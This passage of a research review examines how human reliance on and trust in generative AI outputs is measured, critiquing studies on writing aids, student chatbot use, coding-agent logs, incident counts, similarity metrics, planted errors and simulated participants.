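| Replies that used the suggestion | 92% | 13% |
| Average quality of the reply | 5.77 | 4.34 |

None of the aids significantly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, so there is no evidence that the classifier-era remedy worked here. However, people used a wrong suggestion in only about 18 of 136 tasks, so there was little overreliance to prevent. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, people without forcing followed most of the AI's wrong choices.

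Wrong suggestions can't account for the whole drop in quality either. Even if every reply that used one had scored 0 instead of 5.77, the average would have fallen by only

$$0.133 \times 5.77 \approx 0.77$$

That is about half of the observed drop of 1.43 points. The rest must come from replies that used none of the wrong suggestion. Everyone got wrong suggestions on the same four questions, which may have been harder. On one of them, about maternity leave, the right reply was to admit not knowing and send the employee to a manager. People also had no good draft to start from on these questions. Since nobody worked without AI, the experiment can't separate these causes.

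Being forced to write first may have made people rely more on the AI in tasks without the aids. In those tasks, the write-first group used the suggestion 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlight group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people made up for the earlier effort by relying on the AI when they could. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence for this effect is weak.

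The clearest new finding is that people combined good and bad text. According to one wrong suggestion, an employee could "of course" use the corporate credit card for a private hotel stay. A participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to pay with a personal card. The resulting reply contradicts itself, and a score based on accepting or rejecting advice can't represent it.

Reliance was also hard to detect. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw a wrong suggestion and replaced their reply with a confident paraphrase of it, without pressing the copy button. The raters found AI text in 142 replies, but the software had logged a copy in only 97 of them. In another ten cases, people copied the suggestion but did not use it. Measuring the similarity between texts would catch some of the reliance that the copy log missed, but someone would still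 have to judge whether the borrowed part was right.

### Generated images

Controlled studies of whether people trust the right generated images are hard to find. *Calibrating Trust in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Tennakoon, Danso and Zhao, 2025) seems at first to fill the gap. It describes an experiment in which 360 people each judged about 50 texts, programs and images from a set of 5,000, half of which were faulty. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a fixed one such as a heatmap, and others saw one chosen to suit their expertise, the stakes and the estimated chance of an error. The share of errors that novices caught was reportedly about 16 percentage points higher with the adapted explanations than with none.

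The paper is too inconsistent to rely on. Its abstract names Stable Diffusion as the source of the images, but its description of the method lists only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a system that retrieves documents. The introduction mentions "over one hundred participants" instead of 360. The paper reports no separate result for images, only that the type of output made no significant difference.

The theory behind the adapted explanations has a problem too. It predicts a user's trust as

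$$T = \alpha(1-p) + \beta E + \gamma X$$

where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $E$ the user's expertise, $X$ the effectiveness of the explanation, and the three weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an expert ($E = 1$) with a fully effective explanation ($X = 1$) of an output that is certainly wrong ($p = 1$) would have a trust of 2/3, when it should be 0. In one passage, Tennakoon and colleagues describe the aim as making $T$ as large as possible, and in another as bringing it close to the output's reliability. The first aim would raise trust in bad outputs.

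In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, the images were the input, and people rated text about them. *GLEaN* (2026), by contrast, presents a method for detecting bias in text-to-image systems and explaining it to the public. Its survey experiment gives people one of two treatments with information about generated images and then asks about their beliefs. People could learn from this information that a system is biased without learning which of its images to reject.

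Some faults in image generators, such as gender bias, may not be visible in any single image. If a system responds to "a portrait of person" with a picture of a man, nothing is wrong with that picture. The bias appears only across many images, for example when 95 portraits out of 100 show men. People can therefore calibrate their trust in the system overall, but not in each image, with respect to this bias. Other faults are easier to identify in a single output. One item in the set used by Tennakoon and colleagues was a medical image whose caption reported a tumour where the clinical label recorded no disease. Researchers could test trust in such captions almost exactly as they test trust in a classifier's diagnosis.

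### Students with a chatbot

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 182 students at an American university who used ChatGPT during short quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health in autumn 2023. The students produced 315 conversations, each covering one student's work on one question. Teaching assistants graded the students' final answers, an advantage few field studies have. GPT-4o read each conversation and judged whether ChatGPT's advice was correct, whether it addressed the question, and whether the student followed it.

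The researchers did not ask for a first answer, since students who are still learning may not have one. That rules out the ratios by Schemmer and colleagues, but the published counts still show how often students followed good and bad advice:

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Followed | Right in the end, if followed | Right in the end, if not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 62% | 50% | 43% |
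| Correct but beside the point | 47 | 4% | 1 of 2 | 13% |
| Wrong | 56 | 54% | 57% | 35% |

Students almost never followed irrelevant advice, but often it contained nothing to follow, as when ChatGPT replied that it needed to see the question. Students were much worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. The difference between 62% and 54% could easily be due to chance.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, students ignored ChatGPT's good advice and failed in 46 conversations, or 22% of those with good advice. They followed its wrong advice and failed in 13, or 23% of those with wrong advice. The two kinds of mistake were therefore about equally common when students had the chance to make them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, pointing out that 13 is much smaller than 46, but the counts differ because ChatGPT gave good advice almost four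 times as often as wrong advice.

Oddly, the table also shows that students who followed wrong advice ended up right slightly more often than those who followed correct advice. This result rests on 30 conversations, so chance may explain it, but so may faulty labels. The researchers hand-labelled 30 conversations, gave GPT-4o three to five of them as examples, and compared its labels with their own on the rest. The labels matched more than 85% of the time, but this is a weak check for 315 conversations.

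"Following" advice is also hard to define when the advice is one step in a longer solution. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and got the right one, heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert degrees Celsius to kelvin. The researchers classify this as correct advice that the student followed, but in their note on the example they describe the student as not following it.

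### What the logs of coding agents record

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands. Its developer can record what users approve and when they interrupt, over far more sessions than any experiment could include. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

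Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the logs also fit other explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting, so the rise in interruptions doesn't show whether people supervised more or less overall. Also, people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the tool long before their 750th session.

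Interruptions are not always a sign of distrust either. Users gave missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. Researchers can't judge calibration from the logs because they don't record whether people interrupted more often when the agent was going wrong.

Planting an error can reveal overreliance. Anthropic's product announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, and that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused the one dangerous request planted in their session. The high approval rate could reflect good judgment, since most requests are probably harmless, but the low refusal rate is evidence of overreliance because the planted request was dangerous by design.

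Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) adds estimates of outcomes to usage logs. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A language model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at the task and judged whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure of success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code.

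By that measure, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. Experts also delegated more work per instruction, with the agent taking about 12 actions for each expert instruction and about five for each novice one. One would expect greater delegation to accompany greater success if experts know better what to delegate.

The measures overlap too much to establish this. The model rated people as more expert if they corrected the agent more than it corrected them, and then judged success from the same transcript. It also counted a user's explicit approval as evidence of success. A programmer who approves a faulty program can therefore raise the success rate, although a study of calibration should detect this as overreliance. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone later used the code.

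### Counting incidents of overreliance

Researchers can also start from known harm and look for overreliance among its causes. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, which cover AI of every kind, including classifiers. They used three language models to label each incident as involving overreliance or not, based on its title and description. All three models labeled 147 incidents (11%) as involving overreliance.

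One of the researchers then labelled 100 of the incidents without knowing the models' verdicts. The published agreement rates imply these numbers:

| | Researcher: overreliance | Researcher: no overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Models: overreliance | 26 | 11 |
| Models: no overreliance | 11 | 52 |

They agreed on 78 of the 100, and the errors in the two directions cancel out in the sample. They would not cancel out in the whole database, where the models rejected eight times as many incidents as they accepted. If the same error rates held there, the number of incidents involving overreliance would be roughly

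$$\frac{26}{37} \times 147 + \frac{11}{63} \times 1192 \approx 103 + 208 = 311$$

or 23% of the total, twice the published share. This estimate is shaky, because it depends on one person's labels and because the published figures conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the sample as 50 incidents that the models had accepted and 50 that they had not, yet they report that the models had accepted 37%. They use the count only to describe trends, and advise more raters and a larger sample for anything stronger.

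The incidents establish that overreliance causes harm outside experiments, but even a perfect count of them would not measure calibration. The database does not record people who relied on good outputs, caught bad ones, or lost something by ignoring good advice, so nobody can use it to calculate how often people rely on AI wrongly. The instructions to the models also covered cases where an AI was the sole decision-maker, and in those cases there may have been no person judging the output.

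### Asking people how they rely on AI

Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, argue that writing has no signal of correctness against which anyone could score reliance as appropriate or excessive. They propose asking how students rely on AI instead of whether they do so by the right amount. Their questionnaire has 20 statements, which students rate from 1 to 7, and describes four types of reliance:

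| Type | What the student does | Students who scored highest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | uses AI deliberately and evaluates its output | 131 |
| Instrumental | hands over surface work such as editing | 118 |
| Dialogic | develops ideas in a back-and-forth with the AI | 116 |
| Dependent | hands over most of the writing, ideas included | 17 |

The 382 respondents were undergraduates at one American university. Grouping the statements into five sets fit their answers better than grouping them into four, because using AI deliberately and evaluating its output turned out to be separate habits. This matters for calibration because a student can plan carefully when to use a chatbot and still not check what it writes.

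The number of dependent students may be small partly because few people like to describe themselves as letting a machine write their essays. A high score for critical evaluation also doesn't show that a student can find a mistake. Similarly, the questions about writing outcomes ask whether students use AI to achieve something, such as clearer prose, so a student who outsources everything can score well on them. Hossain and Nawmi point this out themselves.

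Their premise is only partly right, since someone can still check an essay's facts and citations. Even where there is no right answer, the purpose of the work can help decide what counts as good reliance. Hossain and Nawmi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which people who wrote with AI improved their essays more than others did but gained no more knowledge. Their reliance was good if they wanted a better essay but poor if they wanted to learn.

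Questionnaires can reveal something about overall calibration if researchers know how good the outputs were. The IBM employees gave an average rating of 4.36 for how often the suggestions were accurate, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). Half of the suggestions were accurate, so this rating was about right. But people who used suggestions at random could have given the same rating. Only the participants' replies showed that they could usually tell good suggestions from bad ones.

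General surveys of trust have no level of accuracy with which to compare people's answers. For example, the survey for *GLEaN* includes the background statement "I generally trust the outputs of AI systems." One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot's recipes and another of a system that screens job applications. Repeating a question like this over several years could show that trust had risen, but not whether it had become better calibrated.

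## Evaluation designs proposed as replacements

Logs and surveys of everyday use rarely show whether people relied on the right outputs. The scores that can show this for a classifier require a single decision and a known answer. Raees and Papangelis call metrics for generative systems "highly underexplored". Ibrahim and colleagues offer the fullest set of proposals, matching each difficulty with measures that might address it. The left-hand column of the table lists the older assumption that each measure does not require.

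| Older assumption | Difficulty with a language model | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| People decide once | They work with the model over many turns | How much they adopt at each turn |
| People accept or reject the whole output | They keep some parts and change others | Edit distance, similarity of meaning, acceptance of each part |
| One standard of success fits every case | People use the same model for many purposes | Whether people reached their goal |
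| There is a right answer | Advice and creative work may have none | Well-being and later behaviour |
| The final answer shows how well people relied on the AI | Fluent text can hide mistakes | Planted errors and records of checking |

Ibrahim and colleagues propose these measures without testing them, but other researchers have tried several of them. Two further proposals are to replace participants with models and to require researchers to state in advance which decision an explanation should improve.

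### How much of a draft people keep

Edit distance is the smallest number of words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, turn it into a reliance score:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance between the AI's draft and the final text}}{\text{number of words in the longer of the two}}$$

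A draft that someone leaves unchanged scores 1. The researchers ignore common words such as "the", but the example below counts every word.

Suppose the chatbot summarizes Ana's application in five ten-word sentences, each making one claim. It says she earns £30,000, owes £12,000, has had the same job for six years, has never missed a payment and wants the loan for a car. The debt figure is a planted error; the amount in the application is £10,000.

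| What the officer does | Similarity to the draft | True claims kept | False claim kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it unchanged | 1.00 | 4 of 4 | yes |
| Corrects £12,000 to £10,000 | 0.98 | 4 of 4 | no |
| Deletes the sentence about the debt | 0.80 | 4 of 4 | no |
| Deletes the sentence about missed payments | 0.80 | 3 of 4 | yes |
| Replaces 35 of the 50 words but keeps every claim | 0.30 | 4 of 4 | yes |

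Similarity can't distinguish good use from bad here, because deleting the error and deleting a true claim both score 0.80. The scores of the best response and the most careless one differ by only 0.02, and the officer with the lowest score still repeats the error.

Marking each claim in a factual draft separates the false claims that the officer kept from the true ones that the officer removed, and anyone with the application can count both. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, say that false positives and false negatives have no meaning in generative uses, which goes too far for drafts of this kind.

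Software can compare meaning as well as wording. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses one measure for reused phrases and another for paraphrases. Neither counts text the person had already typed into the prompt, which matters because chatbots often repeat what their users say. A measure of meaning would catch the officer who rewrote the summary, but it would probably treat "owes £12,000" and "owes £10,000" as nearly the same sentence.

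Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried four similarity measures on texts that 47 people wrote about a short story by O. Henry. Each person did one task with an AI suggestion and another without. The researchers also compared the unaided texts with the suggestion others had seen for the same task, because texts about the same story will overlap anyway.

| Similarity to the suggestion | Without AI | With AI | p |
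|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The baseline is the most useful part of this design. People who never saw the suggestion scored 0.642 for meaning, so a score of 0.676 is not evidence of heavy borrowing. The differences are small, and only the one for tone would remain significant after a standard correction for four tests. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory.

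Most of the increase came from an analytical task in which people saw a complete answer. In a creative task, where they saw only key points and a structure, the only significant increase was in tone. Welzel and Vincent suggest that outlines lead to less copying than complete answers, but each format appeared with only one task, so the task itself could explain the difference.

Because the researchers had checked that every suggestion was accurate, they use the term "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where harm has been shown. In a follow-up, four students wrote with a live display of how similar their text was to the AI's. One tried to lower the similarity bars and another decided there was room to rely on the AI more, but neither was reacting to the quality of the AI's text.

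Edit distance has the same problem in medicine, where researchers often use it to study AI-drafted replies to patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits may have shortened a correct message.

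Claim-by-claim scoring takes much more work than any of these measures. Software can help divide a text into claims. A system built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues found 88% of the claims people had marked in one collection of texts. But someone still has to decide which claims are true and how much each matters.

### Whether people reached their goal

For tasks without an answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by the user's outcome rather than the model's output. People rely appropriately if they use the model and get the outcome they want, and they overrely if they use it and don't get that outcome. They underrely if they don't use the model and fail at something they could only have achieved with it.

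The definition of overreliance, unlike that of underreliance, doesn't account for what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 100 people write job applications with a chatbot and 30 get an interview. By this definition the other 70 overrelied, although most of them might have failed without the chatbot too.

A randomized control group helps. Suppose 20 out of 100 similar people who write alone get an interview. The chatbot then adds ten interviews per 100 people on average, but the averages don't show whom it helped:

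| | Helped by the chatbot | Harmed by it | Same result either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it never cost anyone an interview | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| If everyone who would have succeeded alone failed with it | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Both rows fit the results, so the chatbot harmed between 0 and 20 people. Researchers could narrow this range by having the same people write some applications with the chatbot and some without, though people may learn from one application to the next.

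Another way to find out what happens without AI is to have people stop using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a randomized experiment that drew on 2,895 people willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. It included eleven daily surveys and a follow-up two weeks after the last one. The title gives the main result. People who would accept $40 may depend on AI less than those who would refuse, so the effect could differ for heavier users.

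An experiment that gave people AI had a similar effect on loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students with an AI-based well-being programme became less lonely over time and felt a stronger sense of belonging, relative to a control group, though the standardized effects were tiny (0.03 and 0.04). The two experiments don't contradict each other, since a programme for students is not a general chatbot. But "AI use" is too broad a category for anyone to say whether people should use more or less of it.

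Outcomes also depend on much besides trust. A good enough model will improve results even for people who accept everything it writes. Judging people by results can also count a sensible decision as overreliance when bad luck leads to a poor outcome, the same fault that Guo, Wu and colleagues found in older measures for classifiers. Ibrahim and colleagues would measure the results of factual tasks immediately but wait days or weeks to measure the effects of advice, and by then other events in a person's life may have affected the outcome.

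### Planting errors and recording checks

Researchers can hide a known mistake in an output, which gives them a right answer for at least that part of it. They can then record whether people pass the mistake on, and whether they open a source, search the web or ask a follow-up question. Recording these checks helps because someone who accepts 20 correct answers without checking any of them gets a perfect score, but would have accepted a wrong answer too.

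The method can work even in creative tasks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people for new uses of a household item and had an AI offer some impossible ones. An impossible use is wrong even if people disagree about which use is the most inventive. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses, which gave them a reason to check the AI's suggestions.

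Choosing how many errors to plant is difficult. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, where researchers drew up reusable experiment designs. For one study of an image classifier, they advise three mistakes in 20 images, because more could quickly destroy people's trust. But three mistakes provide little information about any one participant. A person who notices half of all errors has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three and the same chance of catching none. Many experiments on generated answers instead made half of the answers wrong, which provides more data, but few people would keep using a model that was wrong so often.

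Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of overreliance. As in the maze experiments, that depends on the cost of checking. If a fraction $p$ of outputs are wrong, an undetected error costs $L$ and a check costs $c$, a check that always finds the error is worth making only when

$$p\,L > c$$

If one output in 20 is wrong and each missed error loses £100, checking an output is worth at most £5. An officer who skips a check that costs £10 is therefore acting sensibly, but will still pass on some planted errors.

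They also propose comparing how often people rely on outputs with how often those outputs are right. One might expect the two rates to match in a well-calibrated person, but they shouldn't. Suppose the chatbot is right on 70% of tax questions, the officer is right on 50%, and the officer can't tell which answers are good. Always relying on the chatbot gives 70% accuracy. Relying on it for a random 70% of questions gives

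$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 64\%$$

As with classifiers, the ideal rate of reliance depends on what the person could do alone and how well they can spot errors.

Planted errors, like the mistakes of a simulated AI, may not resemble the model's own. Wrong figures are easy to plant, but it is much harder to omit a fact or mislead through emphasis in a convincing way. Researchers could instead collect mistakes the model has made, check them and reuse them.

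### Following people through a whole task

Researchers can record what people take from the model at each turn as they finish a task in their own way, instead of asking them for one decision. If the chatbot's words make up 10% of the officer's letter after its first reply, 60% after the third and 30% at the end, the officer must have removed or replaced much of the chatbot's text. Ibrahim and colleagues want to use such records to test whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. The design also lets people contest or change the AI's advice, which Raees and Papangelis say reliance research has neglected.

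In the *PaperTrail* experiment, 26 NASA researchers and engineers questioned a chatbot about four papers on missions to Mars and edited two drafts of about 300 words. They used an ordinary interface with source citations for one draft and PaperTrail for the other. PaperTrail splits the chatbot's answers into claims, matches them with evidence from the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions.

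| | Source citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (similarity to the draft) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.67 | 4.08 | 0.438 |

PaperTrail lowered trust but didn't make people edit more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that learning a new interface in limited time may have left people with less energy for editing. As in the five-claim example, their reliance score can't show whether people with PaperTrail fixed the right sentences, so nobody knows whether 0.75 was too much reliance or whether the lower trust was better calibrated.

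The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some of whom had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the tools. That is a reasonable sign of carelessness, but people who rely heavily on AI may behave the same way.

Akbulut and colleagues had 992 participants talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a personal survey, and the third's had no personal information. People's views of the model's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalization, which a single session could not have shown.

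Everyone in the study used a model every day, so there was no comparison group to show the effect of answering the same questions for five days without one. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a session. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to drop out, the remaining participants would seem to warm to it over the week.

Random assignment makes such groups comparable even though their conversations differ, but individuals still get different advice. A compromise is to let people converse freely and then give everyone the same final task with the same planted errors, as Akbulut and colleagues did with the household item.

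### Replacing participants with models

Long experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers give the task to language models instead. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether 14 models that accept text and images could stand in for the participants in five earlier studies. They expected the models only to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, not to match their scores. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

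| Earlier study | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people to predict blood alcohol limits | 0.71 |
| Improving decisions made with a classifier's help | 0.67 |
| Helping health professionals improve a classifier | 0.57 |
| Willingness to act on advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 |
| **All five** | **0.65** |

The best model, GPT-5 mini, had an average correlation of 0.88, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, had 0.31. These averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Without ties, the correlation in those studies could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order would give a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. Two of the Claude models scored −0.5 on the task of improving a classifier.

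Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ be the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The model is sure to get the order right if

$$|\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2| < |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. A model that scored 90% and 89% would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, but one that scored 90% and 91% would reverse it. Matching the human order is hardest when explanations differ little, which the meta-analyses of classifier studies suggest is usually the case. With gaps this small, the human order may be partly due to chance, but the published intervals don't account for that uncertainty.

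The researchers also find that about 100 runs per condition is a reasonable starting point, because a model's ranking changes little after that. More runs make the model's answer more consistent but not more like a person's. All five studies concerned classifiers, recommendations or a known formula, so they don't show whether models can substitute for people who read essays or edit code. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method to complement user studies, not replace them.

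They kept one data set out of their main analysis of reliance because the models did so well unaided that explanations could add little. Poché and colleagues found a related problem in simulation tests, where simulated users had to predict a classifier's labels. On several data sets, these users scored above 0.7 with only the task description and label names, without seeing explanations or examples of the classifier's output.

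As in Hase and Bansal's tests, the classifier was wrong on half of the cases, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. Even a simulated user who matched every one of the classifier's right answers would have to match a share $x$ of its errors, where

$$0.5 + 0.5x = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.4$$

The simulated users made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen it make any, which only a control without explanations can show.

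Hiding the label names behind codes such as "Class_0" created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which code, and it beat every genuine one. They recommend including such a baseline, using several simulators and testing more of the classifier's errors. Their simulators were small models that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also need them less.

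Simulated users can also replace people in conversations. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that simulators with varied user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute when researchers compare AI assistants. But *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found the simulators too cooperative. They rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. AI agents also succeeded more often with the simulators than with real users.

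Both results can be right, because a simulator may rank two assistants correctly while overrating both. The missing behaviour is a serious loss for trust calibration, because people often overrely on an assistant out of boredom, hurry or a wish to avoid effort, and a simulator whose checking never slackens will not reproduce this.

### Stating the decision in advance

The remaining proposal comes from *Position*, in which Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability research has produced methods faster than reasons to use them. They want researchers to specify the task, the people it concerns, the criteria for success and the trade-offs before collecting any data. Experiments should then measure whether explanations improve performance on that task, rather than whether people find them plausible or satisfying. This drops the assumption that an explanation can be good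 regardless of its use.

They support the argument with a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024:

| | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a new method | 77% |
| Claimed to test faithfulness | 56% |
| Gave a formal definition of their aim | 11% |
| Included a user study | 11% |

The researchers used a language model to answer questions about the papers, and its answers matched theirs on 88% of the 25 questions they checked by hand. The 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers with a user study, although whether a paper has one is probably among the easier questions. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 58.8% said they used explanations to increase trust, and 11.8% had run a user study. In their checklist for authors, Moshkovitz and colleagues warn against vague claims such as "helps trust".

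One objection to Moshkovitz and colleagues is that useful standards may emerge from trial and error, as in deep learning, where theory followed practice. They answer that steadily improving predictions gave deep learning a clear sign of progress, which explainability research lacks. The small average effects in the meta-analyses of classifier studies support their answer.

One speaker at the Dagstuhl seminar had found nearly 250 properties that researchers have proposed for judging explanations. Stumpf and colleagues recommend choosing among such criteria by purpose. An auditor needs explanations that are faithful and cover many cases but does not need a measure of reliance, while someone who makes decisions with the system's help needs measures of both performance and reliance.

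The seminar's most detailed template for decision support concerns a nurse who has one free intensive-care bed. The nurse picks a patient, sees an AI's ranking of the patients by urgency, with or without an explanation, and picks again. The AI is right 80% of the time. The design is sound, but it is the judge-advisor procedure with a ranking in place of a label. The seminar's other worked cases, on tumours and job applicants, also use classifiers.

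Researchers could apply the same discipline to generated text. Before testing PaperTrail's display of claims on the loan officer, for example, they could state that it should stop false figures about debts from leaving the bank. They would then count the £12,000 in Ana's summary as the error that matters and ignore the officer's changes of wording. The result would apply only to that use. An officer who catches every wrong debt may still accept a bad argument for refusing the loan, and people use chatbots for far more purposes than researchers can list in advance.
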